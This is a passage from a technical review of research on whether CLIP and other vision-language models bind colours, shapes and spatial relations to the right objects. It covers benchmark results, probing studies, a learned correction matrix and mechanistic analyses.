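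CLIP's 0% on held-out relations looks like another fixed preference. Its errors there were 50.00% swapped objects and 50.00% reversed relations. If CLIP always chose "cube in front of cylinder" for pictures of a cylinder in front of a cube, the error would count as swapped objects when the right caption was "cylinder in front of cube" and as a reversed relation when it was "cube behind cylinder". If the test uses both right captions equally often, always choosing the same wrong caption would produce exactly this split. This is an inference from the totals, but it would also explain why the smaller BLIP model scored 0% on the held-out arrangement and 50.07% on the validation one.

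The larger BLIP's 40% on both harder tasks calls for caution for the same reason. The model wasn't trained on the benchmark, so the "training" pictures were as new to it as the others, yet it scored only 22% to 23% on the training pictures. The higher scores may reflect which combinations happened to be in the final test.

### Is a caption that names one object a fair test?

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh, in *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*, object to captions that mention only part of the scene, because CLIP learned to find the caption that best covers a whole picture. They argue that for a picture of a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow cube" is a better match than "yellow sphere" because it mentions the sphere's colour and the cube's shape. CLIP might therefore choose "yellow cube" even if it encodes which colour belongs to which object.

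The argument seems only partly right. "Yellow cube" covers both objects only for a reader who has already separated the colours from the shapes. If CLIP represented the scene as a yellow sphere and a red cube, "yellow cube" would match neither object. But web captions do usually describe the main contents of a picture, and a caption that leaves out half of a two-object scene may be unusual enough to produce odd scores. Pearson and colleagues kept the one-object captions in their follow-up because, with full captions, a model that recognises only one of the two objects can still pick the right description.

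Koishigarina and colleagues ran the test with full captions, such as "yellow sphere and red cube" against "red sphere and yellow cube". Guessing would be right 50% of the time. CLIP was right 56% of the time on rendered shapes, and 51% and 50% on two sets of more realistic rendered animals, so the incomplete captions can't be the main reason for its failure.

### Few held-out combinations and mostly one model

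The relational result is less secure than the one for colours. Pearson and colleagues dropped "front" and "behind" from the benchmark because even people often find it hard to see which shape is further forward. Lewis and colleagues used only these two relations in their validation and final tests, with one arrangement in each. With only "left" and "right", frozen CLIP still scored 24% on held-out combinations and fine-tuned CLIP 35%, compared with 20% for guessing, so the ambiguity doesn't explain the failure. But the original 0% comes from one arrangement of two shapes, so it isn't a good measure of how badly CLIP understands space.

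Lewis and colleagues acknowledge that results may differ for realistic images, other models and longer descriptions, and that they tested only English. Of these limits, realism has received the most attention since. In *Auto-Comp*, Sbrolli, Matteucci and Yamasaki (2026) generated photorealistic pictures of everyday objects in random colours and tested 20 models from the CLIP family and SigLIP, a similar family with a different training loss. When choosing between a full caption and the same caption with its colours swapped, the models were right between 55% and 76% of the time. The better ones must therefore link colours to objects to some extent, which is unexpected given the results on rendered shapes. A language model that saw only the captions scored 51%, so the wording did not reveal the answer. With three objects and six captions, however, accuracy fell to between 14% and 20%, close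 to the 17% expected from guessing.

Models that process image and text together do better. On the extended benchmark, fine-tuning on a few thousand pictures of simple shapes raised ViLT's score on held-out two-object pairs from 29% to 83%, even with the swapped captions among the choices. Its score on held-out relations stayed near chance, at about 26%. Sbrolli and colleagues found that three generative models, which answer in text, picked the right colours in 88% to 90% of two-object pictures and 82% to 90% of three-object ones.

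Some newer generative models have also solved simple spatial relations. *The Dual Mechanisms of Spatial Variable Binding in Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports accuracies for five of them on left, right, above and below. On pictures of simple shapes, four scored 99% or 100%, and the fifth, Pixtral-12B, scored 55%. The best score on What'sUp, a harder set, was 88%.

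## Where CLIP loses the link between attribute and object

When CLIP scores "red cube" and "yellow cube" about equally for a picture of a red cube and a yellow sphere, the fault could lie in three places. The image encoder may have recorded the colours and shapes but not which colour goes with which shape. The text encoder may have treated the caption as an unordered list of words. Or both embeddings may contain the link in forms that cosine similarity cannot match. A small correction to the existing embeddings might be enough if only the comparison is at fault, but a faulty encoder would need retraining.

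Lewis and colleagues could not separate these cases because all their scores came from comparing an image with a text. Linear probes make this possible by testing one encoder at a time. If a probe trained on CLIP's image embeddings can predict the colour of the cube in new pictures, those embeddings contain the link. A probe trained on caption embeddings tests the text encoder in the same way. If both probes succeed and CLIP still picks the wrong caption, the fault is in how CLIP compares the two embeddings.

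### What the probes recovered

Koishigarina, Uselis and Oh ran these tests for *CLIP Behaves like a Bag-of-Words Model Cross-modally but not Uni-modally*. As a control, they trained encoders from scratch to list the colours in a scene, which doesn't require linking colours to shapes. The table gives the probes' accuracy on scenes of two rendered shapes in eight colours.

| Source of the prediction | Images (%) | Text (%) |
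|---|---|---|
| Probe on CLIP's embeddings | 96 | 100 |
| Probe on encoders trained only to list colours | 66 | 85 |
| Perfect bag of concepts (calculated) | 56 | 56 |
| Random guessing | 12 | 12 |

The baseline here should be higher than random guessing, because a bag of concepts still shows which two colours are present and a probe only has to choose between them. The probe would be right half the time when the colours differ and always right in the one scene in eight where they match, which gives 56%. The control encoders did better than that, so they preserved some of the link between colour and object even though their training did not require it.

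Even an untrained image encoder preserves some of the link between attribute and object. In *How can embedding models bind concepts?*, Uselis, Koishigarina and Oh (2026) used probes to identify both coloured animals in a rendered scene. The probes succeeded for 71% of scenes with an untrained encoder and 96% with CLIP's. Part of the probes' success therefore comes from the embedding's many dimensions, and high accuracy alone doesn't prove that CLIP learned to bind attributes to objects.

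A visual search test gives better evidence of learning. Koishigarina and colleagues hid a red sphere among green spheres and red cubes, so that it added no new colour or shape to the picture. A linear classifier on CLIP's image embeddings detected the sphere with more than 80% accuracy in scenes of up to 35 objects. The classifier did no better than chance with an untrained encoder, and CLIP also did no better than chance when it compared the pictures with captions.

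Crowded scenes weaken the link between colour and object in images. As the number of objects rose from two to ten, the colour probes' accuracy fell from about 90% to about 60% on images but stayed above 80% on text. Part of the drop may be due to a harder task, since a probe had to name every cube's colour when a scene contained several cubes.

### Correcting the comparison with one matrix

If both embeddings contain the link, a suitable translation between them should improve CLIP's choice of captions. Koishigarina and colleagues multiplied each text embedding v by a learned matrix A before comparing it with the image embedding u:

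score = u · (Av)

The matrix has about 590,000 adjustable numbers, far fewer than CLIP. It starts as the identity matrix, which leaves its input unchanged. Both encoders stay frozen while training adjusts the matrix so that correct captions score higher than swapped ones. Accuracy at choosing between a full caption and its swapped version rose from 58% to 95% on new scenes of rendered shapes, and from 50% to 94% on rendered animals.

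The probes help to explain the improvement. The cosine similarity between the probe weights for a shape's colour in image embeddings and those in text embeddings was only 0.20 before the correction and rose to 0.75 afterwards.

On rendered shapes, the matrix worked equally well when trained without deliberately swapped captions, probably because the dataset has only 192 two-object combinations, so any large batch contains many lookalikes by chance. On photographs, a matrix trained without swapped captions matched attributes to objects 64% of the time, barely above CLIP's 63%, while one trained with them reached 69%. This fits the earlier argument that training on ordinary captions seldom rewards a model for matching attributes to objects.

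The correction lowered accuracy on ImageNet from 56% to 46% when the researchers trained it on a standard set of captioned photographs, and to 51% when they used three million web images. Accuracy on What'sUp, which tests spatial relations, stayed at 31% until they trained the matrix on spatial examples, which raised it to 54%.

### Two ways to hold out a red cube

Lewis and colleagues' fine-tuned CLIP chose the right caption for only 0.25% of held-out pictures, far below the 95% here, but the two studies held out different things. Lewis and colleagues kept red cubes out of training altogether, while Koishigarina and colleagues held out only pairings of two objects. Their training data might lack a red cube beside a yellow sphere but include one beside a blue cylinder, so the matrix could still learn about red cubes.

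Koishigarina and colleagues also trained their matrix on the earlier study's data. It scored 1.29% with the original split and 94.3% after they reshuffled the pictures so that every colour-shape pair appeared in training.

The 1.29% is far below chance, so the matrix probably learned to reject held-out pairs, as fine-tuned CLIP seems to have done. We therefore can't tell from this figure how well a matrix trained without this bias would do, but it shows that the 95% isn't evidence of success on new pairs.

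The probes have the same limit. Each probe needed examples of its shape in all eight colours, because a classifier can't learn to answer "red" for cubes if it never sees a red cube. The later study changes the explanation of CLIP's failure, but CLIP as released still matches colours to objects badly, and no method in these experiments made it do so reliably for pairs missing from training.

### Why the link does not extend to new pairs

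Uselis and colleagues looked for the reason in how CLIP builds a scene's embedding. They estimated an embedding for each object by averaging the embeddings of all scenes that contain it, and found that a two-object scene is close to a sum:

scene(red cube, yellow sphere) ≈ u(red cube) + u(yellow sphere)

On scenes of rendered animals, such sums accounted for up to 84% of the variation among image embeddings and 92% among text embeddings. On scenes of rendered shapes, the researchers replaced one object with another by subtracting the first object's embedding from the scene's and adding the second's. The nearest neighbour of the result was almost always the intended scene, but this worked only 38% of the time when the two objects in the scene shared a colour or shape.

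A sum of objects preserves binding only if the objects are more than sums of their concepts. One can write each object as

u(red cube) = u(red) + u(cube) + r(red, cube)

where r is whatever remains after adding the colour and the shape. Swapping the colours in the scene leaves the total of the u terms unchanged, so only the remainders can reveal the swap. They are fairly small. Concepts alone accounted for up to 71% of the variation in image embeddings and 84% in text embeddings, so treating objects as units added only 13 and 8 percentage points.

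The remainders could still follow a rule that extends to new pairs. To look for one, Uselis and colleagues trained small neural networks to predict a scene's embedding from a list of its colours and shapes, then tested them on scenes made entirely of held-out pairs. The predicted embeddings usually showed which concepts were present. But the best accuracy at identifying whole objects was 17% for CLIP's image embeddings and 21% for its text embeddings, and two methods based on decision trees did no better.

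Uselis and colleagues conclude that CLIP's rule for turning concepts into objects is too irregular to extend to new pairs. Each encoder has in effect memorised its own remainder for each pair, so the two encoders' remainders need not match for a pair that neither has learned. If so, a correction such as the learned matrix could work for the pairs in its training data but fail for others.

CLIP's two-encoder design does not itself seem to prevent generalisation. Uselis and colleagues trained pairs of small transformers from scratch, with about 20 million parameters per encoder, and compared their outputs by cosine similarity, as CLIP does. In the main experiments both encoders received symbols instead of pictures, but images of coloured squares and borders gave similar results. With 400 possible objects, the models recognised held-out objects well after training on about half of the 400. With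 2,500 or more, training on about 30% was enough. With 125,000 objects, the largest case, raising the share used for training from 30% to 40% increased accuracy from below chance to nearly perfect.

Lewis and colleagues trained on 14 of 24 colour-shape pairs, or 58%. The share of pairs needed in training rises as the number of possible objects falls, so failure on such a small set is not surprising.

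The models that generalised had a simpler rule, which a formula with a product described best:

scene ≈ (sum of concept vectors) + v₁(red) ⊙ v₁(cube) ⊙ v₂(yellow) ⊙ v₂(sphere)

The symbol ⊙ again means multiplying entry by entry, and the subscripts mark the first and second object. Without the subscripts, the swapped scene would give the same product. Across about 500 models, those that this formula described well also tended to generalise well. When fitted to CLIP, the formula identified almost no held-out objects. But multiplication alone isn't enough, because the multiplicative rule that Lewis and colleagues tried for captions failed on new pairs.

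The small models' training included objects with swapped attributes as wrong answers, which CLIP seldom encounters, so their success doesn't show that more web data would teach CLIP to bind attributes to objects. The tests of CLIP's rule also used at most about 100 possible objects, compared with 400 to 125,000 for the small models, so some of the rule's apparent irregularity may come from having too few pairs to learn it from.

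### An argument that no such embedding could work

Kang, Song and colleagues (2025) argue in *Is CLIP ideal?* that CLIP loses the link between attribute and object because of its geometry, and that no amount of training could fix this. They claim to prove that no space of unit vectors compared by cosine similarity can represent both the basic content of images and which attributes belong to which objects.

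The proof first places a picture of two objects. It should be similar to pictures of each object alone and dissimilar to everything else, and the position that best satisfies this is the sum of the two single-object embeddings, rescaled to length one. Next comes the effect of an attribute. A red car should still be close to other cars, so its embedding is that of a car plus a small shift towards the text embedding of "red":

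i(red car) = (1 − δ) i(car) + p t(red)

Here i and t are image and text embeddings, δ is a small number and p is the size of the shift. For objects that are equally neutral towards "red", such as a car and a ball, p is the same. A red car with a black ball then has an embedding proportional to

(1 − δ) [i(car) + i(ball)] + p t(red) + q t(black)

where q is the shift for black. A black car with a red ball gives exactly the same expression, so no score computed from the embedding could tell them apart.

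The algebra is right, but it assumes that "red" shifts every neutral object in the same way, which removes the remainder r from the start. Kang and colleagues argue that adding random noise to the shift would not help, but a remainder specific to each pair is not random noise, and probes can detect it. The proof also places each embedding at the optimum, while the stated requirements are mostly that one similarity exceed another. An embedding slightly away from the optimum could meet those requirements and still encode the binding. Lo's proof that 512 numbers are enough to rank correct captions above swapped ones supports this.

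Kang and colleagues also conclude that re-projecting CLIP's embeddings cannot by itself repair them, but the learned matrix is such a re-projection, and it brought large gains. Uselis and colleagues make the weaker assumption that a small network would find a simple rule if CLIP had one. Their explanation fits the evidence better because it is consistent with probes detecting binding and also predicts failure on new pairs.

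Kang and colleagues propose a remedy that doesn't depend on their proof. They keep CLIP's vectors for individual words and image patches, compute the similarity of every word to every patch, and train a small network to score the resulting table. On a four-way test with rendered shapes, accuracy rose from 20% to 40%, where guessing gives 25%. On a two-way test of objects' colours, it rose from 63% to 96%.

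### How much the summary vector leaves out

Much of the link may disappear when the image encoder condenses its patch vectors into a single summary. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Formalizing the Binding Problem*, measured this loss in bits. If O is the list of which objects are present and Z is the model's representation, the binding information is

I(O; Z) = H(O) − H(O | Z)

where H(O) is the uncertainty about the list before one sees the representation and H(O | Z) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. They estimated the remaining uncertainty from the errors of trained probes.

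Huang and colleagues used pictures containing 18 objects in six colours and six shapes, with 39.9 bits of uncertainty about which objects were present. For DINOv2-Large, a model trained on images alone, the best probe recovered 19.4 bits (48.5%) from the summary vector, and another probe recovered 36.8 bits (92.2%) from the patch vectors. For CLIP, they combined the summary vector with the average of the patch vectors and counted only information beyond what the colours and shapes reveal. They recovered 48% of that information on flat coloured shapes and 68% on rendered ones.

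These results are compatible with the 96% accuracy of the earlier probes, because the earlier task required much less information. Knowing that a picture contains red, yellow, a cube and a sphere leaves only two possible pairings of colour and shape, so one more bit is enough to identify the right one. In the 18-object pictures, about 33 bits are still needed once the colours and shapes are known, and the summary vector supplied only about 14.

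How the information is encoded also matters. Linear probes recovered only 0.3 of those 33 bits, while probes that multiplied entries of the vector with each other recovered 12.5. For a given caption, CLIP's comparison is linear in the image embedding, so if CLIP stores crowded scenes as DINOv2 does, even an ideal text embedding could not recover most of the binding information.

*Beyond the Doors of Perception* (Lepori, Tartaglini and colleagues, 2024), which Pavlick co-authored, examines how CLIP's image encoder processes patches before summarising them. The researchers fine-tuned the encoder to judge whether two objects had the same colour and shape. In roughly the first six layers, each object's patches exchanged information mostly with one another. The researchers could replace the representation of an object's colour in these layers without disturbing that of its shape, which suggests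 that the encoder represented the two separately but attached both to the same patches. In later layers, more information passed between the two objects' patches, which is necessary for comparing them.

In a harder task, the model had to decide whether two pairs of objects showed the same relation, both "same" or both "different". Lepori and colleagues found one direction in the fifth layer for "same" and another for "different". Adding the "different" direction to a matching pair made the model treat it as a mismatch, whatever the objects looked like. An encoder trained from scratch stayed at chance on this task, but reached 94% with extra training signals that encouraged it to represent colour and shape separately and to make the comparison in stages.

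This work shows that CLIP's image encoder can learn to represent a relation between objects. But the researchers trained it for that purpose and tested only sameness, so the results don't establish that CLIP as released represents "left of" or uses relations when it matches captions.

### Do other designs bind better?

Text-to-image models looked promising early on. In 2023, Kevin Clark and Priyank Jaini turned Google's image generator Imagen into a classifier. According to Pearson and colleagues, it showed some ability to bind shape, size and colour where CLIP failed.

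Pearson, Lewis and their co-authors tested a similar classifier built on Stable Diffusion, an open image generator. The classifier adds noise to a picture and picks the caption that best helps the generator predict that noise. On held-out two-object pairs with five captions, it scored 39% before fine-tuning, slightly above CLIP's 34%. Fine-tuning raised this to 73%, well above fine-tuned CLIP but below ViLT's 83%. In all the remaining errors, it chose a caption with a swapped colour or shape.

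The fine-tuned classifier scored only 52% on the pairs from its training, lower than its 73% on the held-out set. The researchers suspect that the held-out set contained fewer of the colours the classifier tends to confuse, such as yellow and brown, so the 73% may overstate its ability. On held-out spatial relations it reached only 38%. When asked to draw a cylinder to the left of a cone and then one to the right, the generator put the cylinder on the left both times, as in its training pictures.

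Multimodal chat models have a different advantage because they usually pass the patch vectors to a language model, which can use different parts of the picture as it writes. But access to the patch vectors isn't enough. LLaVA-1.5, a 2023 chat model built on CLIP's image encoder, did poorly on the kind of visual search that a linear classifier could solve from CLIP's summary vector.

Assouel, Campbell and Webb (2025), in *Visual symbolic mechanisms*, traced how Qwen2-VL-7B, a chat model from 2024, binds features. They gave it a grid of coloured shapes and a caption that described all but one, and asked it to complete the caption. The model first matches the objects already described to their positions in the picture. It then identifies the missing object's position in layers 18 to 21 and retrieves the colour and shape found there in layers 21 to 27. The model uses position as a label to bind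 an object's features together, whatever those features are.

To check that the model depends on these labels, the researchers swapped the position signals of two objects inside the network and asked for the colour of one. The model gave the colour of the other in 93% to 99% of cases.

The same mechanism accounts for many of the model's mistakes. With nine objects, accuracy was 99% when no two shared a colour or shape and 89% when they did. With sixteen, it was 79% when the objects were more distinct and 59% when many shared features. The position signals were weaker in pictures with shared features. When Assouel and colleagues replaced the weak signals with an average taken from the easier pictures, accuracy rose to 94% with nine objects and 70% with sixteen, recovering about half of the loss. They do not know why shared features weaken the signals, and they tested only this model.
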